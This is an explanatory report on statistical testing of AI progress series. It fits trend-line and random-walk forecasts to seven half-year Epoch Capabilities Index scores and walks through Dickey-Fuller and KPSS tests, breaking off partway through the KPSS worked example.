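# Testing AI capability and compute trends for stationarity and long memory

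## The series, and the question the tests ask

Forecasters of AI progress usually fit a straight line to past values of some measure, such as a score on standard tests or the amount of computation used to train a model, and extend the line. Unit-root tests, stationarity tests and estimates of long memory can help them judge how much to trust the extended line. Statisticians use these methods to assess whether a departure from the trend vanishes by the next observation, fades slowly or is permanent. Much of the method grew out of a decades-long dispute among economists over whether national output returns to its old path after a recession. It applies equally to AI series, but it is harder to use because those series are short.

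OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April 2026. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, gives it a score of 161.71 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), 1.6 points above Epoch's trend line, which stood at 160.13 on that date. The gap is about six weeks of progress at the index's recent pace of 14 points a year. How much a forecaster should now raise the forecast for April 2029 depends on whether departures from the line fade, and how quickly. If they fade quickly, the forecast should hardly change, apart from the slight tilt that one more data point gives to the fitted line. If they never fade, the forecast should rise by the full 1.6 points. If they fade slowly, it should rise by an amount in between.

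Whether departures from the trend are permanent or temporary changes the forecast itself by only a point or two, but it also affects the width of the forecast, because permanent departures accumulate over three years and temporary ones do not. Epoch's 90% interval for GPT-5.5 Pro's score runs from 158.95 to 164.88, so the whole 1.6-point gap could be error in the score, in which case it would not help forecast 2029.

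### Four series

**The Epoch Capabilities Index.** A benchmark, meaning a standard set of test questions, separates models only over a narrow range, since weak models all score near 0% and strong ones all score near 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, dealt with this by joining around 40 benchmarks into one scale covering around 200 models. Their method gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a. Leaving aside the marks a model can get by guessing, the expected score is

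score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

which traces an S-curve: 50% where capability equals difficulty, and flat at both ends. The ECI is the public version of this method and now draws on more than 50 benchmarks. Two models pin down its units, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a value on its own is, as Epoch AI puts it, an abstract number. Ho and colleagues concede that a single number oversimplifies capability, and that developers can optimise a model for particular benchmarks without improving it across the board.

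**METR's 50% time horizon** is the task length at which a model has a 50% chance of success, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI models. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a critical reanalysis of METR's public data covering 228 tasks, puts GPT-4's horizon at 4 minutes. The plot of these horizons against release dates is influential in debates on AI risk. The paper cites a comparison of the plot to the Keeling Curve, the record of atmospheric carbon dioxide that helped guide climate strategy.

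**Training compute** is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Epoch AI estimates 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP for GPT-3, from 2020, and 5.0 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, from July 2025, which is about 1,600 times as much. It labels the Grok 4 figure speculative. Estimates can fall from one flagship model to the next. The GPT-5 estimate, also speculative, is about a sixth of the estimate for GPT-4.5, which came out five months earlier. Epoch's table has no compute figure for many recent leading models, including GPT-5.5 Pro.

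**Computing-hardware cost.** The last series is the price of a fixed amount of computing power, which falls while the other three series rise. Its data begin decades before current AI systems, so it is the easiest of the four to test. But it measures an input to AI development, so a finding about hardware prices may not apply to capability.

Analysts take logarithms of horizons, compute and hardware cost because these quantities change by a roughly constant factor each year, and a logarithm turns a constant factor into a constant step. Horizons of 4, 8 and 16 minutes have natural logarithms of 1.39, 2.08 and 2.77, each 0.69 above the last. Logarithms also make equal percentage departures from trend equal in size. A horizon 25% above trend is one minute above it when the trend is 4 minutes and one hour above it when the trend is 4 hours, but the difference in logarithms is 0.22 in both cases.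 Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) takes the logarithm of METR's horizons because it is approximately linear in time.

The ECI is in effect already on a logarithmic scale, so it needs no log transform. Rearranging the formula above gives ln(score / (1 − score)) = a(C − D), so ten more points of capability add the same amount to a model's log-odds on a given benchmark wherever the model starts. The ECI's zero is also arbitrary, so the shape of a logged ECI series would depend on which anchors Epoch picked.

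### Shocks, trends and intervals

Suppose an index follows a line that rises 6 points every half-year, but its second reading is 109 when the line is at 106. The extra 3 points are a *shock*, the part of an observation that the model could not predict from the past. If no further shock arrives, how far later readings are from the line depends only on how much of this shock persists.

| Half-year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
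|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend line | 100 | 106 | 112 | 118 | 124 |
| Shock disappears at once | 100 | 109 | 112 | 118 | 124 |
| Half of each deviation carries over | 100 | 109 | 113.5 | 118.8 | 124.4 |
| Shock is permanent | 100 | 109 | 115 | 121 | 127 |

*Autocorrelation* is the correlation between a series and its own earlier values. If half of each deviation carries over to the next half-year, the autocorrelation is 0.5 between deviations one half-year apart, 0.25 at two half-years and 0.125 at three. At that rate, GPT-5.5 Pro's 1.6-point deviation would shrink to about 0.02 points by April 2029.

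The words *trend* and *drift* both describe the steady rise, but they imply different forecasts. A trend is a fixed line, so the forecast for half-year 5 is 124 whatever happened in half-year 2. Drift is a constant average change added to the latest value, so a forecast from 109 in half-year 2 adds three steps of 6 and gives 127.

A *stationary* series is one whose mean, variance and autocorrelations do not change over time. AI capability is clearly not stationary, since the best ECI score rose from about 126 in 2023 to above 160 by mid-2026. The open question is whether its deviations from the trend are stationary. If they are, the series is *trend-stationary*, and it returns to its trend after a shock. If only the period-to-period changes are stationary, the series is *difference-stationary*, and shocks shift its level permanently. Statisticians also say that such a series has a *unit root*,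 or is I(1). The simplest case is the *random walk with drift*, in which each value equals the last value plus a constant average change plus a shock.

These two cases are the ends of a scale. The *memory parameter* d is the number of times an analyst must take differences of a series, after removing any trend line, to leave only short-lived dependence. At d = 0 the series needs no differencing and the effect of a shock dies away quickly, while at d = 1 it needs one round and the effect never dies away. When d is a fraction between 0 and 1, the effect fades as a power of the time elapsed, which is much slower than the halving in the table. This lingering dependence is called *long memory*. A forecaster who considers only d = 0 and d = 1 may therefore miss the true value, and over a three-year horizon a shock that fades slowly can look much like one that never fades.

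A *forecast interval* is a range meant to contain a future observation with a stated probability. Epoch AI's line for reasoning models (those trained to work through a problem at length before answering) gives 169.95 for 1 January 2027, with a 90% interval from 166.23 to 176.37. Epoch builds the interval by refitting the line to 500 resampled versions of the index and then adding the typical scatter of models around each line. The scatter is the same size at every date, so the interval widens from 8.0 points at the last fitted date in June 2026 to 10.1 points at the new year only because the 500 refitted lines differ. The procedure is reasonable if departures from the line disappear at once, but if some persist, the interval is too narrow, and increasingly so for later dates.

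### Seven values of the index

The worked example uses the best ECI score at the end of each half-year from June 2023 to June 2026. These scores are drawn from a record series, which includes only models that beat every earlier model. The first six values come from Epoch AI's 2026 data insight on GPT-4's long lead. The seventh comes from a later edition of the index, in Epoch AI's September 2026 insight on the frontier trend.

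| End of | Best model | Value in the example | Change | September edition throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | GPT-4 | 125.8 | – | 126.2 |
| December 2023 | GPT-4 | 125.8 | 0.0 | 126.2 |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 | 4.2 | 130.0 |
| December 2024 | o1 | 142.7 | 12.7 | 142.7 |
| June 2025 | o3-pro | 148.0 | 5.3 | 147.5 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 154.7 | 6.7 | 155.1 |
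| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 7.8 | 162.5 |

All seven values match Epoch's tables after rounding, but they come from two editions of the index. Epoch re-estimates the whole index as it adds benchmarks and models, which changes past scores. In the earlier edition, the best score at the end of June 2026 was 161.3, held by GPT-5.5 Pro, with Claude Fable 5 just behind. The last half-year's gain is therefore 7.8 points in the example, 7.4 in the September edition alone and 6.6 in the earlier edition alone. With six changes to work from, a one-point difference in one of them is not negligible.

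A chart of the seven values cannot settle whether the index returns to its trend, as some calculations made for this report, not by Epoch, show. The average change is 6.1 points per half-year. A least-squares line through the values rises by 6.6 points per half-year and leaves deviations of +4.4, −2.3, −4.7, +1.3, 0.0, +0.1 and +1.2. Least squares minimizes the squared deviations and forces the deviations to sum to zero, so even a pure random walk would seem to return to its fitted line. The deviations here cross zero early and then stay small, but that does not establish that the index returns to its trend. If anything, the changes suggest that it does not, because the index gained 12.7 points in the second half of 2024, when OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, and has not lost that gain since. The gain could be one large permanent shock or the start of a steeper trend.

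### What researchers have published

A brief search found no published unit-root, stationarity or long-memory test of the ECI or METR's time horizons. The search did not cover training compute, and such a test may well exist for any of the three.

The closest work on the capability series addresses the shape of the trend. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to four measures in its April 2026 report, including the ECI and the logarithm of METR's horizons. The curves were a single straight line, a line with at most one bend, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and five curves that steepen over time. Epoch fitted each curve to the early data, scored its predictions of the later data, then added one observation to the early data and repeated the process. It compared the curves mainly by their error over the following six months. The separate lines did best on three of the four measures.

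This is a sensible way to choose between curves, and it tests them on data that was not used to fit them. But all eight candidates are fixed functions of time. The comparison did not include a random walk with drift, so it cannot show whether a forecaster should change the forecast for 2029 when a model lands above the best curve. Epoch also describes its ranking method as approximate and not a formal statistical test.

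Formal tests exist for related subjects. *The "Gold Rush" in AI and Robotics Patenting Activity* (2026) applies two standard tests to counts of AI patents, and other work deals with productivity. Neither patents nor productivity directly measures what a model can do, so those results cannot substitute for a test of the ECI. The test results for the seven values above are therefore original calculations from Epoch's published scores. They have not been peer reviewed, and anyone who intends to rely on them should recompute them first.

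## Steady trend or random walk with drift: two forecasts from one history

A trend line and a random walk with drift give nearly the same forecast of the ECI for mid-2028, about 187 points, but the random walk's 95% interval is twice as wide.

### The two models

Let y_t be the best ECI score at the end of half-year t. The trend-line model is

y_t = a + bt + u_t

where a and b fix the line and u_t is a shock. In this simplest version the shocks are independent, so a high score in one half-year has no bearing on the next. The random walk with drift is

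y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + e_t

where μ is the average change and e_t is a shock. The previous value y_(t−1) was itself y_(t−2) + μ + e_(t−1), so substituting it gives y_t = y_(t−2) + 2μ + e_(t−1) + e_t. Repeating the substitution back to the start gives

y_t = y_0 + μt + e_1 + e_2 + … + e_t

Both models are therefore a straight line plus noise. In the trend-line model the noise is only the current shock, and in the random walk it is the sum of every shock so far. The variance of a sum of t independent shocks is t times the variance of one, so the random walk's typical distance from the line grows with the square root of time. It is twice as large after four half-years as after one, and four times as large after sixteen.

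### Deriving the forecasts

**The trend line.** A least-squares line always passes through the average of the data. With ȳ for the average score, t̄ for the average date and b̂ for the estimated slope, the forecast for a future date t* is

ȳ + b̂(t* − t̄)

This forecast contains three errors. The future score will have its own shock, with variance σ². The average ȳ includes the average of T past shocks, which has variance σ²/T. The estimated slope has variance σ²/Sxx, where Sxx is the sum of the squared distances of the dates from t̄, and the forecast multiplies the error in the slope by t* − t̄. These errors are uncorrelated, so their variances add up. Replacing σ² with its estimate s² gives

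forecast variance = s²(1 + 1/T + (t* − t̄)²/Sxx)

**The random walk.** Here the forecaster starts from the last observed score and adds the average change once for each of the h steps ahead:

y_T + hm, where m = (y_T − y_1)/n

and n = T − 1 is the number of changes. Only the first and last scores affect m, because the ones in between cancel out. The true future value is y_T + hμ plus the next h shocks, so the forecast error is

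h(μ − m) + e_(T+1) + … + e_(T+h)

If K² is the variance of one shock, the h future shocks contribute hK². The average m has variance K²/n, and multiplying it by h multiplies the variance by h². Hence

forecast variance = K²(h + h²/n)

In both cases the forecaster also has to estimate the size of the shocks from a few observations, so the interval should use Student's t distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal. The degrees of freedom are T − 2 for the line and n − 1 for the random walk, which are equal because T scores give n = T − 1 changes. With seven scores there are 5 degrees of freedom, and a 95% interval extends 2.57 standard errors either side of the forecast, compared with 1.96 for a normal distribution.

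### Two ranges for mid-2028

The seven half-year scores average 141.4. Their dates, numbered 1 to 7, average 4, and the squared deviations from that average sum to 28 (Sxx). Mid-2028 is date 11, four half-years after the last score.

The fitted line rises 6.64 points per half-year, and s is 3.16. Its forecast is 141.4 + 7 × 6.64 = 187.8. The forecast error variance is 3.16² × (1 + 0.14 + 1.75), so the standard error is 5.4 and the 95% interval is 187.8 ± 13.8, or 174.0 to 201.6.

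The six changes average 6.12 points, with a standard deviation K of 4.20. The random-walk forecast is 162.5 + 4 × 6.12 = 187.0. Its variance is 4.20² × (4 + 2.67), which gives a standard error of 10.8 and an interval of 187.0 ± 27.9, or 159.1 to 214.9.

The same calculation for other dates shows how the ranges separate.

| End of | Trend line | Random walk with drift |
|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 167.9 ± 10.6 | 168.6 ± 11.7 |
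| June 2027 | 174.6 ± 11.6 | 174.7 ± 17.6 |
| June 2028 | 187.8 ± 13.8 | 187.0 ± 27.9 |
| June 2030 | 214.4 ± 19.0 | 211.4 ± 46.7 |

The forecasts for December 2026 are almost identical, so the next score is unlikely to show which model is right. The central forecasts stay close after that only by coincidence in this data. The fitted line ends 1.2 points below the last score but rises half a point more per half-year than the average change, so the two differences nearly cancel out over four half-years.

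Neither range is exact. The random-walk range for mid-2028 extends below the 162.5 points that Claude Fable 5 has already scored, even though a record can fall only if Epoch revises its scores. Such revisions affect the random walk more than the trend line. Adding one point to the last score raises the random-walk forecast for mid-2028 by 1.7 points, because it lifts both the starting point and the average change, and raises the trend-line forecast by 0.9 points.

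### Why both intervals keep widening

If a forecaster knew the true slope and the true size of the shocks, the line's forecast variance would be σ² at every horizon h, and the random walk's would be hK². In practice, forecasters have to estimate the slope, and Sampson (1991) showed in *The Effect of Parameter Uncertainty on Forecast Variances and Confidence Intervals* that both variances then grow with the square of the horizon. An error of half a point per half-year in the slope becomes an error of two points after four half-years and ten points after twenty, whichever model is right. In the ECI example, uncertainty about the slope accounts for about 60% of the line's forecast variance for mid-2028 and 40% of the random walk's. The forecast band around the line should therefore widen with the horizon, even if the forecaster is certain that the index returns to a fixed line.

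Sampson's result does not make the two models equivalent. Clements and Hendry (2000) pointed out in *Forecasting with Difference-stationary and Trend-stationary Models* that it holds only if the length of the history stays fixed while the horizon grows. Even then, the variances grow at the same rate but differ in size. With T observations and shocks of equal size, the random walk's variance approaches roughly T²/12 times the line's, which is about 4 times with seven observations and 133 times with forty. More data helps both models, but it improves the estimate of a fixed line's slope much faster than the estimate of a random walk's drift.

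Long-range forecasts are also sensitive to assumptions that can barely be tested against the data. Koop, Osiewalski and Steel, in *Bayesian Long-Run Prediction in Time Series Models*, found that different prior assumptions can lead to similar conclusions about a model's parameters but very different predictions.

### The cost of choosing the wrong model

Each interval above is correct only if its own model is correct. Clements and Hendry called it artificial to compare the trend line and the random walk with each assumed true in turn, since at most one of them generated the data. They also worked out the effect of choosing the wrong model. If the true process is a fixed line with independent shocks and the forecaster knows the slope, using the random walk doubles the expected squared error at every horizon, because it carries forward the last deviation from the line, which does not persist.

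The same reasoning gives the standard errors below for the ECI example in mid-2028. These are original calculations and assume that the estimated shock sizes (3.16 and 4.20) are the true ones.

| True process | Trend-line forecast: actual error | Trend-line forecast: reported error | Random-walk forecast: actual error | Random-walk forecast: reported error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed line | 5.4 | 5.4 | 6.5 | 10.8 |
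| Random walk | 11.6 | 5.4 | 10.8 | 10.8 |

The choice of model has little effect on the central forecast. If the index is a random walk, a forecaster who extends the trend line makes errors only about 7% larger than one who uses the right model, but reports less than half the actual uncertainty. If the index follows a steady trend, a forecaster who assumes a random walk reports an interval that is too wide by about two-thirds. The interval that is too narrow is more dangerous for anyone who needs to prepare for unusually fast or slow progress.

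Longer histories make these misstatements worse. Clements and Hendry simulated series of 100 observations. The trend-line regression's standard error for the slope was about 12 times too small when the data came from a random walk, and the random-walk model's was about 10 times too large when the data came from a fixed line.

Their simulations also covered a fixed trend with deviations that fade slowly. When 90% of each deviation carried over to the next period and the history had fewer than 50 observations, the random walk gave more accurate forecasts than the correctly specified trend model. The trend model requires estimating three parameters rather than one, and a slow return to the trend differs little from no return over short horizons. With seven observations, the random walk could therefore forecast the ECI better even if the ECI does eventually return to a trend.

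### Evidence from 53 technologies

Seven scores cannot show which model forecasts better, but the records of other technologies can. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested a random walk with drift on the costs of 53 technologies. They started from Moore's law, which was originally Gordon Moore's prediction that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. In the law's general form, the cost of a technology falls by a constant percentage each year. Earlier researchers had usually fitted a line to the logarithm of cost.

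They gave several reasons for using the random walk. Costs are a time series, so it is natural to model each year's cost as a change from the last. In a random walk, forecast errors grow with the horizon even when the forecaster knows the parameters, as one would expect of technology. The random walk also gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially over short horizons. They did not rely on unit-root tests, because most of their series were too short for such tests to be effective.

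Most of the data came from the Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant fall in cost, including crude oil and nuclear electricity. Most of the remaining 53 are chemicals, but the set also includes solar panels, Japanese beer, DNA sequencing and several kinds of computing hardware. The cost of transistors, which have 38 years of data, fell about 39% a year. The cost of memory chips (DRAM) fell about 36% a year and that of hard disks about 44%.

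The test was a *hindcast*, in which the researcher pretends to be at some past date and forecasts what happened next. For each technology and each possible starting year, Farmer and Lafond estimated the average change and its standard deviation from only the latest five changes, then forecast every later year for which they had data. Such a short window wastes information, but it allowed 8,212 forecasts, of which 6,391 were for no more than 20 years ahead.

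A 10% forecast error is more surprising for a stable technology than for a volatile one. To pool the errors, Farmer and Lafond divided each one by K̂√(h + h²/5), where K̂ is the standard deviation estimated from the same five changes. If the random walk model is right, the rescaled errors should follow one Student's t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom, whatever the technology or the forecast horizon h.

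The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the average squared error was about twice as large as it should have been. Farmer and Lafond attributed the excess to *autocorrelated noise*, meaning that an unusually large fall in cost tends to precede another. They changed the model to

y_t − y_(t−1) = μ + v_t + θv_(t−1)

so that a shock v_t moves the cost by v_t this year and by a further θv_t next year, with no later reversal. They kept the same central forecasts and used θ only to widen the intervals. A value of 0.63 matched the errors across all 20 horizons. To check the fit, they simulated 10,000 copies of the whole exercise and compared the simulated errors with the real ones. The comparison did not reject θ = 0.63, but it strongly rejected θ = 0.

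The parameter θ also helps distinguish the two models. Under a fixed line with independent shocks, each change equals b + u_t − u_(t−1), which is the same equation with θ = −1, so a shock reverses completely the following year. Farmer and Lafond set aside eight technologies with estimates close to 1 or −1, which they took as a sign of estimation problems or a badly fitting model. They found positive values for 35 of the other 45, so shocks in most of these series tended to build up rather than reverse. This result calls for some caution because many of the costs are yearly averages, and averaging a random walk over each year creates positive autocorrelation by itself.

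The sign of θ is better established than its exact value. The weighted average of the estimates for individual technologies was 0.25, well below the 0.63 needed to match the forecast errors. The higher figure may partly reflect other sources of error, such as changes in slope, which Farmer and Lafond left in the data and did not model separately. They could not establish that the model was correctly specified, but forecast errors shrank as they lengthened the window from 4 changes to 16, roughly as expected if each technology's slope and volatility are stable.

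Farmer and Lafond then applied the method to solar panels. Using 33 annual changes up to 2013, they estimated an average fall of about 10% a year and a standard deviation of 0.15 in the logarithm of price. A panel cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, so the central forecast for 2030 is about $0.15. They estimated about a 5% probability that the price in 2030 would be higher than in 2013. Without the correction for autocorrelated noise, the same formula gives a probability of about 1%, while the central forecast is unchanged.

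### Time or experience

A forecaster might do better by using something that drives progress, instead of time, as the predictor. Wright's law, which dates from a 1936 study of aircraft manufacture, says that cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues compared it with Moore's law on 51 technologies, again by hindcasting, in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017). They wrote both laws in terms of changes, so that shocks accumulate in each. They also gave Wright's law an advantage by assuming that the forecaster knows future production.

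Even so, Wright's law was only slightly more accurate, and the two laws usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts. Lafond and colleagues explained that the laws behave alike because cumulative production grows at a nearly constant rate. If the rate were exactly constant, a fixed percentage fall in cost with each doubling of cumulative production would also be a fixed percentage fall each year, and the two laws would be the same equation. Actual growth is close to constant because adding up many years of output smooths out the fluctuations. Their approximation implies that if production grows by 10% a year with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the growth of cumulative production has a standard deviation of only about 2 points.

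Lafond and colleagues also examined persistence by regressing the level of cost on the level of cumulative production and testing whether the deviations from this relationship were stationary. The deviations generally did not test as stationary, which favours a model of changes rather than levels. Lafond and colleagues described these checks as preliminary because such tests are unreliable in short series.

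AI forecasters have the same difficulty separating the effects of time and effort. If compute and spending have grown steadily, a line against time and a line against compute will fit past capability about equally well. Their forecasts would diverge only if investment growth changed, and that is when forecasters would most need to know which line to trust.

### The case for a fixed trend

The random walk is a poor model when something pulls a series back towards its trend. A shortage of raw materials can raise a price for two years and then end. A company that misses a published engineering target may spend more to catch up, and one that gets ahead may ease off. In such cases, a forecast should not carry the latest deviation forward indefinitely.

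In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues took the fixed-trend approach. They compared six proposed laws of progress on 62 technologies, fitting each by least squares to all the data available before the forecast date. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. They considered starting each forecast from the last observation, as in a random walk, but decided against it, partly to be consistent with how earlier researchers had presented these laws and partly because the fixed lines gave more stable errors.

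The price of solar power rose in the years before 2009, partly because materials had become more expensive, and industry experts expected the rise to be temporary. Nagy and colleagues' forecast therefore drops sharply in its first year, back to the long-run trend line, and gives 6 cents per kilowatt-hour for 2020 and 2 cents for 2030. Under a random walk, the rise would have been permanent. Nagy and colleagues knew something about the cause of the rise that is not in the price series, and such information can justify forecasting a return to trend even when the series is too short to demonstrate one.

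A fixed trend can also do well over very long horizons. Clements and Hendry forecast British national income using data from 1870 to 1993. The trend line was more accurate than the random walk 75 and 100 years ahead, but less accurate 25 and 50 years ahead. But the long-range comparison depends on very few forecasts, and the intervals around the trend line were generally too narrow.

A steady pace of progress is not evidence that a technology will return to a fixed trend line, because a random walk with drift also has a steady average pace. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) attributes a field's pace of progress at least partly to technical causes, such as how the components of a design interact, and less to investment or talent. If that is right, it would explain why progress keeps a similar pace for decades, but not why a technology that gets ahead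 of its trend should later fall back to it.

For cost series, the evidence favours the random walk, at least for horizons of a few years. Farmer and Lafond noted that Nagy and colleagues' short-term forecasts, made on similar data, were less accurate on average than their own.

### From costs to AI scores

Some evidence suggests that the ECI will behave like these technologies. Farmer and Lafond found that volatility rises almost in proportion to the rate of improvement, and the ECI fits this pattern. Converted to yearly terms, its average gain is 12.2 points and its standard deviation is about 5.9 points, a ratio of 0.49. The ratio is 0.48 for transistors, 0.55 for hard disks and 0.84 for memory chips. The comparison is fair because the ratio does not depend on the index's arbitrary units, but six changes give only a rough estimate.

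If shocks to the ECI build up as they do in the cost data, even the random-walk interval is too narrow. With θ = 0.63, the range for mid-2028 widens from ±27.9 to about ±35. The wider range is only illustrative, because Farmer and Lafond estimated θ from yearly changes in cost, not half-yearly changes in an index, and their formula is approximate for so few observations.

Several differences weaken the analogy. Costs in dollars are measured directly, whereas Epoch estimates each ECI score from benchmark results. An error in one score need not carry over to the next model's, and such errors push θ down towards −1, the value for a fixed line. Farmer and Lafond also selected technologies that had improved over their whole recorded history, and most were chemicals, not computing hardware. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, whereas both forecast formulas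 assume a constant slope. Leaving out the flat second half of 2023 raises the mid-2028 forecasts to 192.8 for the line and 191.9 for the random walk. This change of starting date moves the central forecast about six times as far as switching between the models does.

The best evidence would be a hindcast on the ECI itself, but the seven scores allow only one hindcast with a window of five changes. From the scores up to December 2025, the random walk predicts 160.5 for June 2026 and the trend line predicts 160.2. The actual score was 162.5, so both forecasts were about two points too low.

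## Unit-root and stationarity tests in short series

A hindcast on seven scores cannot distinguish a fixed trend line from a random walk with drift, but there are formal tests for this. The null hypothesis of the Dickey-Fuller test is that shocks are permanent, and that of the KPSS test is that they fade. The simplest form of each test does not reject its null hypothesis on the ECI, but small changes to the tests' setup can produce every other combination of results.

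### The Dickey-Fuller regression

Let u_t be the deviation of a series from its trend line, and suppose that a fraction φ of each deviation carries over to the next period:

y_t = a + bt + u_t, where u_t = φu_(t−1) + e_t

Setting φ = 0 gives the simple trend-line model, and setting φ = 1 gives the random walk with drift, which has a unit root.

David Dickey and Wayne Fuller published a way of testing for φ = 1 in 1979. Writing each deviation as y minus the trend line, and then subtracting y_(t−1) from both sides, gives a regression that an analyst can run by ordinary least squares:

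Δy_t = α + δt + γy_(t−1) + e_t

Here Δy_t is the latest change, y_t − y_(t−1), and γ = φ − 1. If the series has a unit root, γ and δ are both 0, which leaves a random walk with drift. If the series follows a fixed line with independent shocks, γ is −1, because the next change cancels the whole deviation. If half of each deviation carries over, γ is −0.5.

The *null hypothesis* is the assumption being tested, here γ = 0. The test statistic is the estimate of γ divided by its standard error. An analyst rejects the unit root if the statistic falls below a *critical value*, chosen so that this would happen in only a small share of samples, such as 5%, if the series had a unit root.

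### Why the test needs its own critical values

In an ordinary regression with plenty of data, the 5% critical value for a one-sided test is −1.64. That threshold is far too lenient here. The estimate of γ is too low on average when the true value is 0, because even a random walk seems to return to a line fitted to it. More data reduces this bias but reduces the standard error just as fast, so the test statistic stays centred below 0 however long the series is.

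The statistic does not follow any standard distribution. MacKinnon (2010), in *Critical Values for Cointegration Tests*, worked out the critical values by simulation. He chose 30 sample sizes between 20 and 1,400 and ran 500 experiments at each one, with 200,000 simulated series per experiment. He then fitted a curve through the results, so that anyone can calculate a critical value for a given sample size. For the regression above, the 5% value is

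−3.410 − 4.390/T − 9.04/T² − 45.4/T³

where T is the number of changes in the regression.

The regression has two other versions, one without the trend term δt and one without the constant α as well. MacKinnon's curves give these 5% critical values:

| Changes in the regression | No constant or trend | Constant only | Constant and trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | −1.96 | −2.99 | −3.60 |
| 50 | −1.95 | −2.92 | −3.50 |
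| 100 | −1.94 | −2.89 | −3.46 |
| Very many | −1.94 | −2.86 | −3.41 |

The right version of the test depends on what the series would look like if it were stationary. With no constant or trend, the alternative to a unit root is a series that fluctuates around zero. MacKinnon advises against this version because its assumptions are so unrealistic. With a constant, the alternative is a series that fluctuates around a fixed level, and with a trend, around a line.

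Whether the test includes a trend term makes a large difference for the ECI. With a constant only, the estimate of γ is +0.10 and the statistic is +0.6, which is far from rejecting a unit root. That result is uninformative, because a steadily rising index does not fluctuate around a fixed level. Adding a trend term changes the estimate to −1.06 and the statistic to −3.3. However, a trend term uses up data and pushes the critical value further from zero, so including one that the series does not need reduces the test's power. The correct choice of constant and trend terms is one of the two main themes of Campbell and Perron's (1991) guide to unit-root tests, *Pitfalls and Opportunities*.

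### Allowing for autocorrelated changes

The basic regression assumes that the shocks e_t are independent, which Farmer and Lafond found to be usually untrue of technology costs. The *augmented Dickey-Fuller (ADF) test* allows for autocorrelated shocks by adding past changes to the regression:

Δy_t = α + δt + γy_(t−1) + c_1Δy_(t−1) + … + c_kΔy_(t−k) + e_t

The analyst adds lags until the residuals show no autocorrelation, then tests γ as before. In long series the critical values are the same as without the lags. In short series each lag uses up a larger share of the data, because it adds a coefficient to estimate and removes an observation from the start of the sample.

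The *Phillips-Perron test* keeps the basic regression and adjusts the test statistic for autocorrelation afterwards. This leaves fewer coefficients to estimate, but the test rejects a true unit root far too often when a rise in one period tends to be followed by a fall in the next. Measurement error in the ECI would produce this pattern.

Graham Elliott, Thomas Rothenberg and James Stock designed a more powerful test, *DF-GLS*, in 1996. When φ is close to 1, ordinary least squares estimates the trend line poorly, which weakens the test. They therefore estimate the line after subtracting most of the previous value from each observation:

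y_t − (1 − 13.5/T)y_(t−1)

The DF-GLS test subtracts a fraction of the previous value from each value in the series and transforms the constant and trend in the same way. It then fits the trend line to the transformed data, removes that line from the original series and runs the ADF regression without a constant or trend. With T = 100, the fraction is 86.5%. The test was designed for longer series than the seven ECI scores, for which the formula gives −93%, so it would add most of the previous value instead of subtracting it.

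### A test that starts from stationarity

Failing to reject a unit root is weak evidence for one, because tests on short series often fail to reject any null hypothesis. Kwiatkowski, Phillips, Schmidt and Shin therefore published a test in 1992, known as KPSS, that takes stationarity as the null instead. In the version for series with a trend, the null is trend-stationarity.

The analyst fits a trend line by least squares and adds up the deviations û from it in order:

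S_t = û_1 + û_2 + … + û_t

If deviations are short-lived, positive and negative ones soon cancel out and the running total S_t stays small. If the series is a random walk, it spends long periods on one side of the line, and the running total grows large. The test statistic is

KPSS = (S_1² + S_2² + … + S_T²) / (T²λ²)

where λ² is an estimate of the variance of the deviations. An analyst who expects some short-lived autocorrelation adds it to λ²:

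λ² = c_0 + 2 × [sum over j from 1 to L of (1 − j/(L + 1))c_j]

Here c_0 is the average squared deviation, and c_j is the sum of the products of deviations j periods apart, divided by T. The analyst chooses the number of lags L. Large values of the statistic are evidence against stationarity, and the 5% critical value is 0.146.

### Reading the two tests together

Since the tests have opposite null hypotheses, analysts often run both. There are four possible outcomes.

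| | KPSS does not reject stationarity | KPSS rejects stationarity |
|---|---|---|
| **ADF rejects a unit root** | Evidence for a fixed trend. Deviations should fade in the forecast. | Neither simple model fits. The series may have long memory or a break in its trend. |
| **ADF does not reject a unit root** | The data cannot separate the models. The forecaster should report both intervals. | Evidence for a unit root. Shocks should accumulate in the forecast. |

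The results favour one of the two models only when exactly one test rejects, and even then they do not prove it, because both tests can be wrong in the same direction. For example, a series with φ = 0.95 and 40 observations looks much like a random walk, so ADF will usually fail to reject and KPSS will often reject, even though the series returns to its trend.

With a short series of any kind, the unit-root test and the stationarity test normally both fail to reject their null hypotheses. This result does not imply that the truth lies halfway between the two models.

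### The tests on the ECI

The calculations below are original and use the same seven half-year scores as the forecasts for mid-2028.

The Dickey-Fuller regression fits three coefficients to six changes, which leaves 3 degrees of freedom. The estimate of γ is −1.055 with a standard error of 0.317, so the statistic is −3.33. For six changes, MacKinnon's formula gives critical values of −4.60 at the 5% level and −3.77 at the 10% level, so the test does not reject a unit root at either level. Using an ordinary t table by mistake would give a critical value of −2.35 and lead to rejecting the unit root. With the scores from Epoch's September edition throughout, the estimate is −1.05 and the statistic is −3.34.

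**KPSS.** The running total of the deviations from the fitted line behaves as follows.

| Half-year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
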